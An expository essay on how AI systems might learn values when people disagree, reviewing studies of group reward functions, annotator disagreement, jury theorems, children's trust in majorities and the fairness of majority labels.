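These tests were easier than real life in one important way, because the simulated agents combined their values by multiplying and adding, exactly as the program assumes. An earlier version of the method used data from real people, but only for one-off choices. The program also sometimes found two groups with different weights that led to the same behaviour, so it is risky to draw strong conclusions from the weights themselves.

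The assumption that people agree on what values mean can also fail. Two people may both rank kindness first, although one thinks it kind to tell a writer the truth and the other thinks it cruel. They would disagree about which of two reviews is kinder, and the program would have to fit a single reward function for kindness to both answers, which would average their definitions of kindness.

### What an ethnic average hides

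Oliveira and colleagues sorted the players of their onion-sharing game by ethnicity in advance and inferred one reward function for each group. They began by cutting the first round of play into 2,958 clips, each running from when a participant picked up an onion to when they put it down. In 476 of these, the participant left the onion for the other player. In the resulting reward functions, if having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other player having an onion is worth 0.27 to the Latino group and 0.08 to the White group.

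In the donation task, the agent started with 5 units of money and its neighbour with 2. Both had expenses at every step, and the agent received a larger salary. At each step, the agent could keep its money or donate one unit. The researchers reused the two weights and added a penalty for running out of money. Both groups' agents tended to donate when they had plenty and the neighbour had little.

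The agent with the Latino group's weights predictably gave away more, since it had the larger reward for its neighbour having money. The test shows that a reward function can guide behaviour in a task it did not come from. Because no people played the donation game, the test does not show whether the participants' own generosity carries over in the same way. Oliveira and colleagues suggest having people play it, and mention a reason for doubt: Maasai men in East Africa play a well-known trust game differently when researchers present it as a local gift-giving tradition.

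The bigger problem is disagreement within each group. Based on the averages and standard deviations the researchers report, ethnicity accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how much people shared. If sharing in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61% of the time. Sharing can't follow a bell curve exactly, because amounts can't be negative, but the two groups clearly overlap a lot.

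The Latino group might have resembled the imaginary sharers and keepers. If half of its members had passed about one onion for every two soups and the other half had passed none, the average would match the real one, and the standard deviation would be 0.24, close to the actual 0.28. The researchers don't report how the individual scores were spread, so we can't tell whether the group was split this way. If it was, its agent has values that few of its members hold.

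Oliveira and colleagues found that men shared more than women, and that this gap was about twice as large as the one between the ethnic groups. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants. The researchers confirmed that the Latino participants still shared significantly more as a group. However, they trained the agents on clips sorted only by ethnicity, so part of the difference between the agents may come from the different proportions of men in the two groups. Pooling the clips also gave more influence to participants who moved more onions, since each onion counted separately.

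How much people shared also depended on how the other player had treated them. In the second round, participants swapped sides and the computer-controlled player helped about half of them. Those it helped roughly doubled their sharing in the third round, while the others shared about as much as before. The reward functions come from the first round and have no feature for past help, so neither agent could learn to return a favour.

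For comparison, the researchers trained one agent only on clips in which someone shared and another only on clips in which nobody did. They could also have used the same data to group the participants themselves by how they played, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues group their simulated agents. That would have shown whether each ethnic group contained several distinct ways of treating the other player.

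### Whose values to adopt

A learner that has worked out what different people value still has to settle on its own values. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents a mathematical model of how children might do both.

In the model, a person's moral outlook is a set of weights on other people's welfare. Person i judges an outcome by this sum:

(1 − γᵢ) × own welfare + γᵢ × (αᵢⱼ × the welfare of j, added up over everyone else)

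Here γ measures how much i cares about others in general, and αᵢⱼ measures how much i cares about j in particular. Most of α comes from general principles, each with its own weight: caring about family, one's own group, everyone, those who have returned one's favours, and members of a wider cooperative community. A cousin from the same town would count under several of these. The rest of α is personal attachment, such as love for a parent.

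The learner watches people choose, for example, between keeping something and giving a larger benefit to someone else, and infers the weights that make those choices likely. The model is hierarchical because it simultaneously estimates each person's weights and the average weights in that person's group. For a new person from a familiar group, it starts with the group's average and revises its estimate as it observes what that person does. Oliveira and colleagues' method estimates only the group average, whereas this one allows for individuals who differ from it.

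Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner saw up to 2,000 choices, mostly by its family and its own group. It soon estimated their values accurately but remained unsure about the other group's.

The learner chooses its own values by trying to match the people it cares about. For each person, it squares the differences between its own weights and theirs, adds them up, and multiplies the total by how much it cares about that person. It then picks the weights that minimize the sum over everyone. This is squared error again, so the result is an average, weighted by how much the learner cares about each person. If a mother gives family a weight of 0.8 and a father gives it 0.2, a child equally attached to both ends up at 0.5. A child three times as attached to the mother ends up at 0.65.

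Averaging weights is safer than averaging positions on a road. The average of the two drivers' positions hit the obstacle that both had avoided, but if both parents' weights favour helping one person over another, the averaged weights do too. Many people also live comfortably with a moderate preference for their family.

The learner's values also affect whom it learns from next. A child who starts out attached only to a caregiver takes on the caregiver's values. If these include caring about the whole group, the child begins to care about other members and mixes some of their values into its own. In the simulations, learners with a strong attachment kept values close to their caregiver's, while learners with a weak one drifted towards their group's average.

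Matching others can't produce values that nobody around the learner holds, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add a second process, in which people change their principles to fit their feelings. For example, Huckleberry Finn grows fond of Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and his fondness conflicts with his principles, which give black people little weight. He can resolve the conflict by caring more about people in general. In one simulation, a quarter of each generation formed a new attachment to someone chosen at random, and concern for outsiders became dominant within three generations. This took about ten generations when people formed attachments mainly to those they met often, who were mostly from their own group. Without the second process, values hardly changed.

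These results come from simulations of two equally sized groups with similar values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave open whether a minority's values would survive or disappear into the majority's after a few generations. They suggest that machines could learn values in the same way. But a child starts out attached to whoever raises it, while an engineer would have to decide whose values a machine should care about first, and the model provides no basis for that choice.

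## When people judge the same thing differently, is it error or a difference in values?

A learner has to choose between people's values only if their values really differ. For a long time, machine-learning researchers mostly assumed that disagreement came from mistakes. When several annotators labelled an item, researchers kept the majority label and threw the rest away.

### From noise to information

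*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) was an early challenge to the view that disagreement is error. Annotators read medical sentences and said how two highlighted terms were related. They all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus, but split over one about people who, when antibiotics were scarce, used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. The second sentence only implies that antibiotics treat typhus, and the split showed that it was a worse example for teaching a machine how people express the idea of treatment.

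Using medical experts did not solve the problem, because they often marked relationships they knew to be true even when the sentence did not express them.

Aroyo and Welty conclude that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, which goes well beyond their evidence. Annotators can reasonably disagree about what a sentence expresses, but whether antibiotics cure typhus doesn't depend on how many annotators think so.

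*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested whether disagreement is only noise. For each of about 500 pairs of short sentences, 50 online workers used a slider to mark how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. The ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve if the pair has one right answer that people miss by varying amounts, but two peaks if people read it in two different ways.

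For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. For most pairs, the single curve did just as well. Where the mixture used extra peaks, these usually improved the predictions, so other raters split the same way. The disagreements also persisted when the researchers collected more ratings and varied how much context the raters saw.

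Plank (2022) introduced the usual name for this kind of disagreement, "human label variation", in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. The term covers genuine disagreement, subjective judgements and questions with several plausible answers, but not mistakes. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 and described a "consensus trap", in which annotation practices still treat disagreement as technical noise.

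### Five causes

In a survey of the field, Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, trace disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators. For a learner, it helps to divide the causes a little more finely:

- Slips. An annotator was labelling a text about Jesuit missionaries in Asia and gave as a reason that "the speaker does not understand", which looks like a note on some other text. The example comes from Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*.
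- Vague instructions. Aroyo and Welty's annotators had to choose between "cause" and "side effect" for a drug whose users showed signs of a disease. Most experts could not tell which one the sentence expressed.
- Ambiguous items. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" could, strictly, be about a talking cage, as Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, point out.
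- Missing context. "Oh, that's just perfect" may be praise or sarcasm, and an annotator who sees only those words has to guess.
- Different values. Someone asks a chatbot for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply lists some, and another says that physical discipline is unacceptable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found annotators split over which reply was better.

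These causes can combine. Two people may disagree about whether a joke is offensive partly because they imagine different speakers and partly because they have different standards.

### Asking again, and asking more people

The simplest test for slips is to ask the same person the same question twice. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

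How often people contradict themselves gives a baseline for judging how often they disagree with each other. Two people with the same tendencies, each inconsistent a quarter of the time, would disagree a quarter of the time. OpenAI's contractors disagreed in about 27% of comparisons, so in principle nearly all of their disagreement could have been inconsistency. But their task was different, and the only way to find out would be to ask the same contractors the same questions again. Consistent answers can also be wrong, since a person who mistakenly believes that vitamin D has nothing to do with bone fractures will give the same wrong answer every time.

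Adding raters gives a more accurate picture of how answers are split. Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of answers stabilized at around 15 to 20 workers per sentence. But a stable split could come from slips or from lasting differences of opinion, since both can produce the same totals. To tell them apart, researchers need to know who gave which answer, so they can see whether the same people keep dissenting.

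Aroyo and Welty use such records to find careless workers. They first set aside the least clear sentences, so that they don't penalise workers for getting a difficult batch. They then look for workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. This protects dissenters whose answers generally match another worker's, but someone who is the only member of a minority in the pool could look just like a careless worker.

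Other evidence can help distinguish error from a difference in values. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three research assistants mark the emotions in Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Two labelled most of the 1,677 sentences, but the third labelled only 184. The researchers decided that she had not really engaged with the task, and treated her blanks as missing answers rather than as a sign that she found the novel unemotional. The sentences she chose were not the most emotional ones, she mostly left blanks when she could have selected "no emotion", and she had done similarly sparse work on other tasks.

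### Asking for reasons

To separate errors from genuine variation in their VariErr dataset, Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators check their own reasoning. Four annotators each read 500 pairs of texts and decided whether the second text followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons made sense, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

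The annotators stood by 88.6% of their reasons. Removing the rejected labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each pair still had an average of 1.5 different labels, so errors explained part of the disagreement, but much of it remained. These proportions would probably be different in ordinary data, because the researchers drew their texts from pairs that annotators had already disagreed about.

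An unpopular label was often not a mistake. Of the 100 labels that the fewest annotators had chosen, 42 were errors, and annotators still stood by the other 58.

When the researchers instead kept only the reasons that most of the other annotators accepted, agreement rose to 0.69, but this filter can remove minority views along with mistakes. It can also keep reasons that the annotators who gave them have since rejected. In one example, annotators read that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each and had to say whether it followed that an insert could cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text mentioned cents, not dollars. Two of the three others accepted that reason, but the annotator who gave it later rejected it, since a low minimum price does not rule out a high maximum.

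Chew and colleagues reanalysed the VariErr judgements to find out where the variation came from. Their statistical model separates how hard each item is, how strict each judge is, and whether particular pairs of annotators tend to accept each other's reasons. They recommend clarifying the items and instructions if difficult items explain most of the variation, and keeping the separate answers if stable differences between people explain it. They conclude that stable differences better explain the variation in VariErr.

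Their numbers are less clear-cut. Differences between items produced about four times as much variation as particular pairings of annotators did (0.94 against 0.23). Differences between judges produced the most (1.16), but that may only mean some judges are stricter than others. The pairings also include people judging their own reasons, which they may be inclined to accept, and there were only four annotators. Chew and colleagues call this kind of pattern evidence, not proof, of several valid readings, because annotators who share a bad habit would also keep agreeing with each other.

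### Clarifying the question

Researchers can also give annotators the missing context and ask them to judge again. If annotators agree once they know who said "Oh, that's just perfect" and why, their disagreement was about the facts. If they still disagree, it becomes more likely that they have different standards.

Stricter instructions can produce agreement in a less useful way. Aroyo and Welty give the example of a sentence that says Monica Lewinsky came somewhere "to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". The official guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so they had to record her as located in the capital she had just left. Aroyo and Welty found that more precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels, so this kind of agreement shows only that annotators followed the rule.

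### Why people prefer different answers

Most of these tests use tasks about what a text means, but Zhang and colleagues studied the kind of data that companies use to train chatbots. They obtained each annotator's judgments of the response pairs in two existing datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five.

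Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where every preference was slight. Strong preferences on both sides were rarer, at 11% and 15%. The researchers read a sample of the contested pairs and noted what seemed to divide the annotators. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

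| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
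| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Many of these preferences are fairly minor, and a chatbot can give short answers to the people who prefer them without changing the answers it gives others. However, the researchers were partly guessing at the causes, because they inferred them from the texts without asking the annotators for reasons. When three of the researchers sorted the same examples, they agreed only moderately (about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

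A reward model could still be useful if it gave contested responses similar scores, since engineers could then find them and treat them differently. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model gave a smaller score gap to a strongly contested pair of responses than to a pair people agreed on. Guessing would succeed half the time. Models that give each response a single score succeeded between 40% and 49% of the time, even when trained on every annotator's answer and not just the majority label, so they generally didn't score contested responses any closer together.

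Models that predict a range of scores for each response did better. They picked out the contested pair 58% to 65% of the time, and the best of them predicted individual preferences about as accurately as the ordinary models. So the wording of a prompt and its responses is a not very reliable clue to whether people will disagree.

### When several answers are acceptable

Comparisons can also make people seem more opposed than they are. Someone who picks one of two good answers may be happy with the other too. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. If annotators have to choose one date, the other disappears from the training target.

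The researchers showed 20 Malaysians questions about religion, language, work and other local issues, each with three chatbot answers, and let them accept as many answers as they liked. Three people judged the answers to each of the 107 questions, and for 79% of the questions, a majority accepted at least two answers. For example, all three participants accepted practical advice about using Malay in a private company, and two of them also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business habits.

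The 79% figure could arise even without several shared points of view. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or about 65%. If every rating were independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of the questions would still have two or more answers with majority support. The study does show that people often accept more than one answer when they can, as they did in 70% of cases.

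Four of the nine people who ranked replies to a draft put blunt criticism last, but the ranking doesn't show whether they found it unacceptable or merely liked it least. A learner would need to ask them that separately.

### Does it help to know someone's group?

If values differ between groups, a learner might predict a person's judgement from their age, gender, politics or culture. Researchers have found such differences, mostly in judgements about offensive language. For example, conservative annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Xu and Jurgens also cite a study in which people's moral values influenced what they found offensive more than their geographic or cultural background did. Demographic traits don't consistently explain disagreement in tasks such as rating how similar two words are.

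Groups may also disagree because one knows more about the subject. For example, people from a community label its gang-related language differently from academic annotators, possibly because they understand it better.

Even when groups differ widely, many people can disagree with the majority of their own group. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that asked young Malaysians whether to keep ethnic-based privileges for Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and indigenous groups. 73% of Malay respondents supported keeping them, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. A learner that guessed people's views from these majorities would be wrong about more than a quarter of the Malay respondents and about a third of the East Malaysian ones. Statisticians call assuming that what is true of a group is true of its members the ecological fallacy. In the onion-sharing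 game, ethnicity predicted individuals' behavior even less well.

Researchers disagree about how much demographic information improves predictions of individual judgements. In a 2023 study, Orlikowski and colleagues added one trait at a time to a model of toxicity ratings, which improved predictions no more than assigning people to groups at random. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue that single traits are too crude. When they combined education, politics, age, gender, race and other traits, their score for predicting individual hate-speech labels rose from 0.415 to 0.725, where 1 is perfect.

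Most of this improvement seems to come from a weak starting point. When Zhang and Çöltekin used a different language model to process the text, the score was 0.702 without demographic information and only 0.710 with it. The models without demographic information also learned from majority labels, while the others learned from individual answers, which could explain some of the difference. Nearly everyone in the hate-speech test set had also labelled some of the training data, so a detailed profile may have helped the model recognise particular people. A better test would use people whose answers the model had never seen.

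People with similar profiles can still disagree. Ohman and Koufakou's two engaged annotators were both women in their mid-20s studying language technology or a related field, but they chose the same main emotion for a sentence only 42% of the time. A learner that can observe a person's own judgements should give them more weight than the person's group.

### Averaging, asking and deciding

A learner can average out careless mistakes by collecting more answers, as long as people err in different directions. If most annotators misread a sentence in the same way, more answers will only make the learner more confident in the wrong reading. In that case, checking the annotators' reasons is more useful.

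If a request is ambiguous or leaves out important context, the learner should ask what the person means, or cover the likely readings if asking would be a nuisance. Current ways of grading chatbots can discourage this. Zhang and colleagues had a language model score responses to unclear prompts out of ten. Responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48, and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. In another benchmark, they found six unclear prompts where a chatbot had asked a question, and its response lost in five. Training a model to do well on such tests would teach it to guess when a prompt is unclear.

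Collecting more answers or asking a clarifying question does not resolve a conflict of values. In the question about disciplining a pet, adding annotators would only measure the split more precisely, and asking the owner what they want would not settle it because the objectors are concerned about the animal. Someone has to decide whether the owner's view or the objectors' view should prevail.

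## When is it right to follow the majority?

The simplest way to settle a disagreement is to follow the majority. There are two main reasons to do this. A majority may be more likely to be right than any one person, which assumes there is a right answer. A majority vote may also be a fair way to decide, even if nobody is right or wrong. A learner that copies the majority needs to know which reason applies, because the two reasons fail in different circumstances.

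### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose nine people judge whether a defendant is guilty, and each has a 60% chance of being right, regardless of what the others think. The chance that exactly k of them are right is:

C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of nine. The majority is right if at least five people are, so the answer is the sum of the chances for five, six, seven, eight and nine:

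25.1% + 25.1% + 16.1% + 6.0% + 1.0% = 73.3%

If judges choose independently between two answers and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of 99 judges is right about 98% of the time, and this approaches 100% as the group grows. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right about 27% of the time, and larger groups do even worse.

These figures average over close and lopsided votes. The chance that a particular majority is right depends only on its margin. If guilt and innocence were equally likely to begin with, each vote for "guilty" multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote for "innocent" divides them by 1.5. In a 5–4 vote, all but one vote cancel out, so the majority has a 60% chance of being right, the same as a single judge. A unanimous vote of nine has a 97% chance. Some datasets have only three annotators per item, and if equally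 reliable annotators split 2–1, the majority label is no more trustworthy than one annotator's answer.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the theorem assumes that there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, that each judge does better than a coin toss, and that the judges' errors are independent.

People can do worse than a coin toss when a question is misleading, but a learner that knows how often each person errs can still use their answers. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) simulated annotators who were wrong more often than right. As the crowd grew, a method that accounted for each annotator's error rate produced labels that came to treat two demographic groups as the true labels did, while majority labels did not.

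Independence fails when people copy each other. If three of the nine judges make up their own minds and two others copy each of them, the nine votes are only as good as three, and the majority is right 65% of the time. Independence also fails if everyone relies on the same evidence. A thousand jurors who all trust one forged letter will all be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. In *Jury Theorems* (2016), they argue that independence and competence are in tension. For example, discussing a case may make jurors better informed but also more likely to share a mistake.

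Annotators often don't judge independently. According to *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), companies increasingly ask people to check a machine's labels instead of writing their own, and people tend to confirm a plausible suggestion. Workers who fear losing their pay may also give the answer they think the company wants. If five annotators agree for either reason, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people who judged independently.

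### When preschoolers trust a majority

Children start following majorities early. Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009), in *Going With the Flow*, showed 16 three-year-olds and 16 four-year-olds a video of four women with three unfamiliar objects. A voice asked for "the modi", and three women pointed to one object while the fourth pointed to another. Over four trials, the three-year-olds chose the majority's object 2.69 times on average and the four-year-olds 2.81 times. Choosing at random would give an average of 1.33 among all three objects, or 2 between the two that the women had pointed to.

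Two members of the majority then left, and the remaining one disagreed with the dissenter about the names of new objects. The children had 11 chances to say whom they would ask, whose word they accepted and who was better at naming things. They favoured the woman from the majority about 7 times, compared with 5.5 by chance. So they remembered who had agreed with the others and treated that agreement as a sign that a person was reliable.

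The children might have been drawn to the object with more hands pointing at it. In a second experiment, with 33 new children, two women pointed with one hand each and the dissenter pointed with both hands. Three-year-olds still chose the majority's object 2.53 times out of four on average, and four-year-olds 3.19 times.

Following the majority works especially well for learning words, because a word means whatever its speakers agree it means. Einav (2014), in *Does the Majority Always Know Best?*, tested a question that one person was better placed to answer. She told 103 children aged 4 to 6 that a hidden drawing showed, for example, either a ball or an orange. Four puppets looked at it separately, and three said it was a ball while one said an orange. Some children were told that the dissenting puppet had drawn the picture, and the others that an absent person had drawn it and the dissenter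 had only taken it out of an envelope.

The table shows how many times out of four the children sided with the majority. Guessing would give 2.

| Age | Dissenter drew the picture | Dissenter only handled the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.06 | 2.31 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 3.15 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 3.47 |

Five- and six-year-olds followed the majority when everyone knew equally little, but sided with the dissenter when the dissenter was the artist. Four-year-olds also trusted the artist, but otherwise showed no clear preference for the majority. This is surprising given the results of Corriveau and colleagues. Einav suggests that children may rely on consensus more for words than for other things.

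It is less clear how well the youngest children understood why the artist knew best. Only 6% of the four-year-olds in that condition mainly justified their choices by saying the puppet had drawn the picture, compared with half of the six-year-olds. But young children often can't explain a choice they made for a good reason.

### Three opinions from one piece of evidence

Children find it harder to notice when a majority's members are not independent. Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with 492 children aged 4 and 5, reported in *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*. An example with two jars shows why independence matters. One jar has five red balls for every yellow one, and the other has the reverse. Someone secretly picks a jar and draws from it. Each red ball multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red jar by five,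 and each yellow ball divides them by five. If three people each see a different red ball and a fourth sees a yellow one, the odds are 25 to 1 in favour of the mostly red jar. But if the three people all saw the same red ball, the odds are even, because there is only one red ball against one yellow.

In the second experiment, 192 children watched a similar game with toy fish and frogs. Three adults looked into opaque cups, where they saw either a separate toy each or the same toy, and all three named the same jar. Then either a fourth adult saw a new toy and named the other jar, or the children saw a toy of their own that was evidence for the other jar.

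The children sided with the majority about 72% of the time against the fourth adult and about 45% of the time against their own toy. Whether the three adults had seen one toy or three made no reliable difference, either here or in the first experiment, which had 108 children.

Children could probably handle the statistics. In the third experiment, Gelpí and colleagues removed the adults and showed another 192 children toys in clear cups, either three of one kind and one of the other, or one of each. The children chose the jar that matched the three toys about 81% of the time, and split almost evenly when there was one of each. So they could weigh toys they saw themselves, but perhaps could not work out what the adults had seen from what they said.

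This skill seems to develop over the next few years. Gelpí and colleagues describe earlier research in which 8- and 9-year-olds trusted people who had answered separately over people who had looked at each other's answers, while 5-year-olds did the opposite. Adults usually notice shared evidence when it is obvious but can miss it otherwise. A program that only counts labels can't detect shared evidence unless someone records what each annotator saw before answering.

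### When the majority approves of something wrong

Most of these questions have a factual answer. In *What Makes Children Defy Majorities?*, Enesco, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues (2016) also asked 68 Chinese and 82 Spanish children, mostly aged 4 to 6, about right and wrong. Some heard three teachers give the same opinion, while others also heard a fourth teacher disagree.

When a drawing was ambiguous, the children mostly trusted the three teachers. One drawing showed a girl on the ground in front of a swing, with another girl standing behind it. When three teachers said the second girl had pushed the first, 88% of the children agreed, and a dissenter made no clear difference. When three teachers said a similar fall was an accident, about a third of the children who heard a dissenter sided with her.

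The researchers then described a girl who had left another child out of her birthday party. In a separate group of 48 children who didn't hear from any teachers, nearly everyone said this kind of exclusion was wrong. The table shows how many children agreed with three teachers who said it was fine.

| | No dissenter | One dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese children | 65% | 6% |
| Spanish children | 22% | 12% |

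Nearly all the Chinese children rejected the majority's view once they had a single ally. Part of this effect may come from the wording. Children who heard no dissenter had to say whether the three teachers were right or wrong, while the others only had to choose which side was right. Agreeing with one teacher is easier than telling an adult that three teachers are wrong. The wording was the same in both countries, though, so it doesn't by itself explain why Spanish children were more willing to contradict a unanimous group. Enesco and colleagues tentatively suggest that the Chinese children deferred more to adults, or assumed that the teachers had a good reason.

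People can also agree aloud with a majority without being persuaded. Haun and Tomasello found in 2011 that preschoolers conformed to a majority less when they answered privately. A learner that counts public answers may therefore overestimate how many people hold the majority's view.

A dataset that keeps only majority labels records a three-to-one vote the same way as a unanimous one. Yet the Chinese children responded very differently to the two, mostly accepting the exclusion in one case and almost always rejecting it in the other.

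### Fairness when nobody is mistaken

Condorcet's theorem can't justify a majority vote between blunt and gentle criticism if people simply like different things. But the vote may still be fair. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way to choose between two options that meets four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats voters alike, so it doesn't matter who cast which vote.
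- It treats the options alike, so if everyone reversed their vote, the result would reverse too.
- It responds to votes. If an option is winning or tied and someone switches to it, that option wins.

The example of the nine people with a draft shows why. Suppose a rule does not choose blunt criticism when five of them vote for it. Since the rule treats the options alike, it can't choose gentle criticism with five votes either. So blunt criticism must at least tie when it has only four votes. If one more person switches to it, the last condition makes it the winner. But it now has five votes, which contradicts the assumption.

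May's theorem is a strong argument for majority rule if all four conditions are appropriate, but sometimes they aren't. A jury shouldn't treat "guilty" and "innocent" alike, because punishing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Someone who thinks a needlessly harsh review does more harm than a needlessly gentle one might likewise require a two-thirds majority for blunt criticism, and five votes out of nine would not be enough. The theorem also covers only two options. With three or more, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, although here blunt criticism beats each alternative 5–4.

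### The permanent minority

The more serious objection is that the same people may lose every time. May's theorem concerns a single decision, so it doesn't address this. If the nine people vote on a hundred drafts and their tastes don't change, the five who like blunt criticism get their way every time and the other four never do, even though every vote counts equally.

Another argument for majority rule comes from the Rae–Taylor theorem. Under the theorem, majority rule gives each person the best chance of getting their way if everyone is equally likely to prefer either option. For example, if nine people each decided by tossing a coin, each would be on the winning side about 64% of the time. Nobody would know in advance who would lose, so all nine would have the same reason to accept the rule. This argument doesn't apply to people who already know they will always lose.

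A defender of majority rule can reply that any other choice disappoints more people. If five people want blunt criticism and four want gentle criticism, always being gentle would disappoint five people instead of four. Taking turns, with blunt criticism on five of every nine drafts, would give the five their way 56% of the time and the four 44%. The average person would then get their way on 51% of drafts, down from 56% under majority rule. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much it matters that everyone sometimes gets their way.

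Whether to follow the majority also depends on how much each person cares. If blunt criticism makes five people slightly happier and four people miserable, the majority's choice makes the group worse off overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that majority rule maximises total benefit only if everyone has the same amount at stake.

Some questions may not be for the group to decide. The economist Amartya Sen argued that each person has a private sphere in which only their own preference should count, such as which side they sleep on. How a chatbot comments on someone's private draft arguably belongs in that sphere, so the writer's preference should decide, just as the older children in Einav's study let the artist say what the drawing was. Following the majority is more defensible when everyone has to live with the same answer.

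The same annotators may not always be outvoted. Someone in the minority on bluntness may be in the majority on length or format, which divide annotators more often than safety does. Researchers can check this only if they know how each annotator voted.

### Whose views majority labels leave out

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) was an early check of how well majority labels match each annotator's answers. It used three existing datasets, on hate speech, sentiment and emotion. When people marked comments for disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators scored below 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About a third of the 1,481 sentiment annotators also had very low scores. For joy, the majority labels matched most annotators about equally well, so how evenly majority labels represent annotators depends on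 the question.

A low score may reflect carelessness or an unusual point of view, but it may also be partly due to chance, since the sentiment annotators labelled only about 40 items each. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared them by race, gender and politics to see whether some groups were outvoted more often than others. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Scores did not differ significantly by gender or politics.

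White annotators agreed with the majority only slightly more than Black annotators did. If scores in both groups followed bell curves, a randomly chosen White annotator would match the majority better than a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55% of the time. The significance test's reported degrees of freedom imply about 2,390 scores, but the dataset has 1,481 annotators. This may be a misprint, or the test may have counted some people more than once, which would make the gap look more certain than it is. The results are stronger evidence that majority labels fit some individuals badly than that they fit one race badly.

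Later research supports the concern about individuals. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied a dataset in which three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their label. Among 950 test posts with some disagreement, 405 split only between "hateful" and "offensive". On these posts, pairs who chose different labels highlighted much the same words, with about as much overlap as pairs who chose the same label. Many annotators therefore seem to have noticed the same insult but disagreed about whether it was hateful or offensive. The dataset doesn't include the annotators' backgrounds, so it can't show whether particular groups judge such posts differently.

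Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) did have such information for a set of chatbot conversations. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, they trained a simple model of how each annotator judged safety and found that demographic groups differed systematically in which concerns mattered most to them.

Majority labels would understate minority views even if every group were fairly represented. If 40% of people find a joke offensive and nine people chosen at random vote on it, the majority will call it offensive about 27% of the time. With 99 voters, the figure falls to about 2%. A majority vote filters out the less common view, which is useful when the people who hold it are mistaken but not when they have different values.

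Annotators are rarely a random sample. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a popular site for hiring annotators, are disproportionately young and white. The view held by most of a small group of annotators may therefore be a minority view among the people who will use the system. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) argues that researchers should look for cases where the people targeted by a statement disagree with most annotators.

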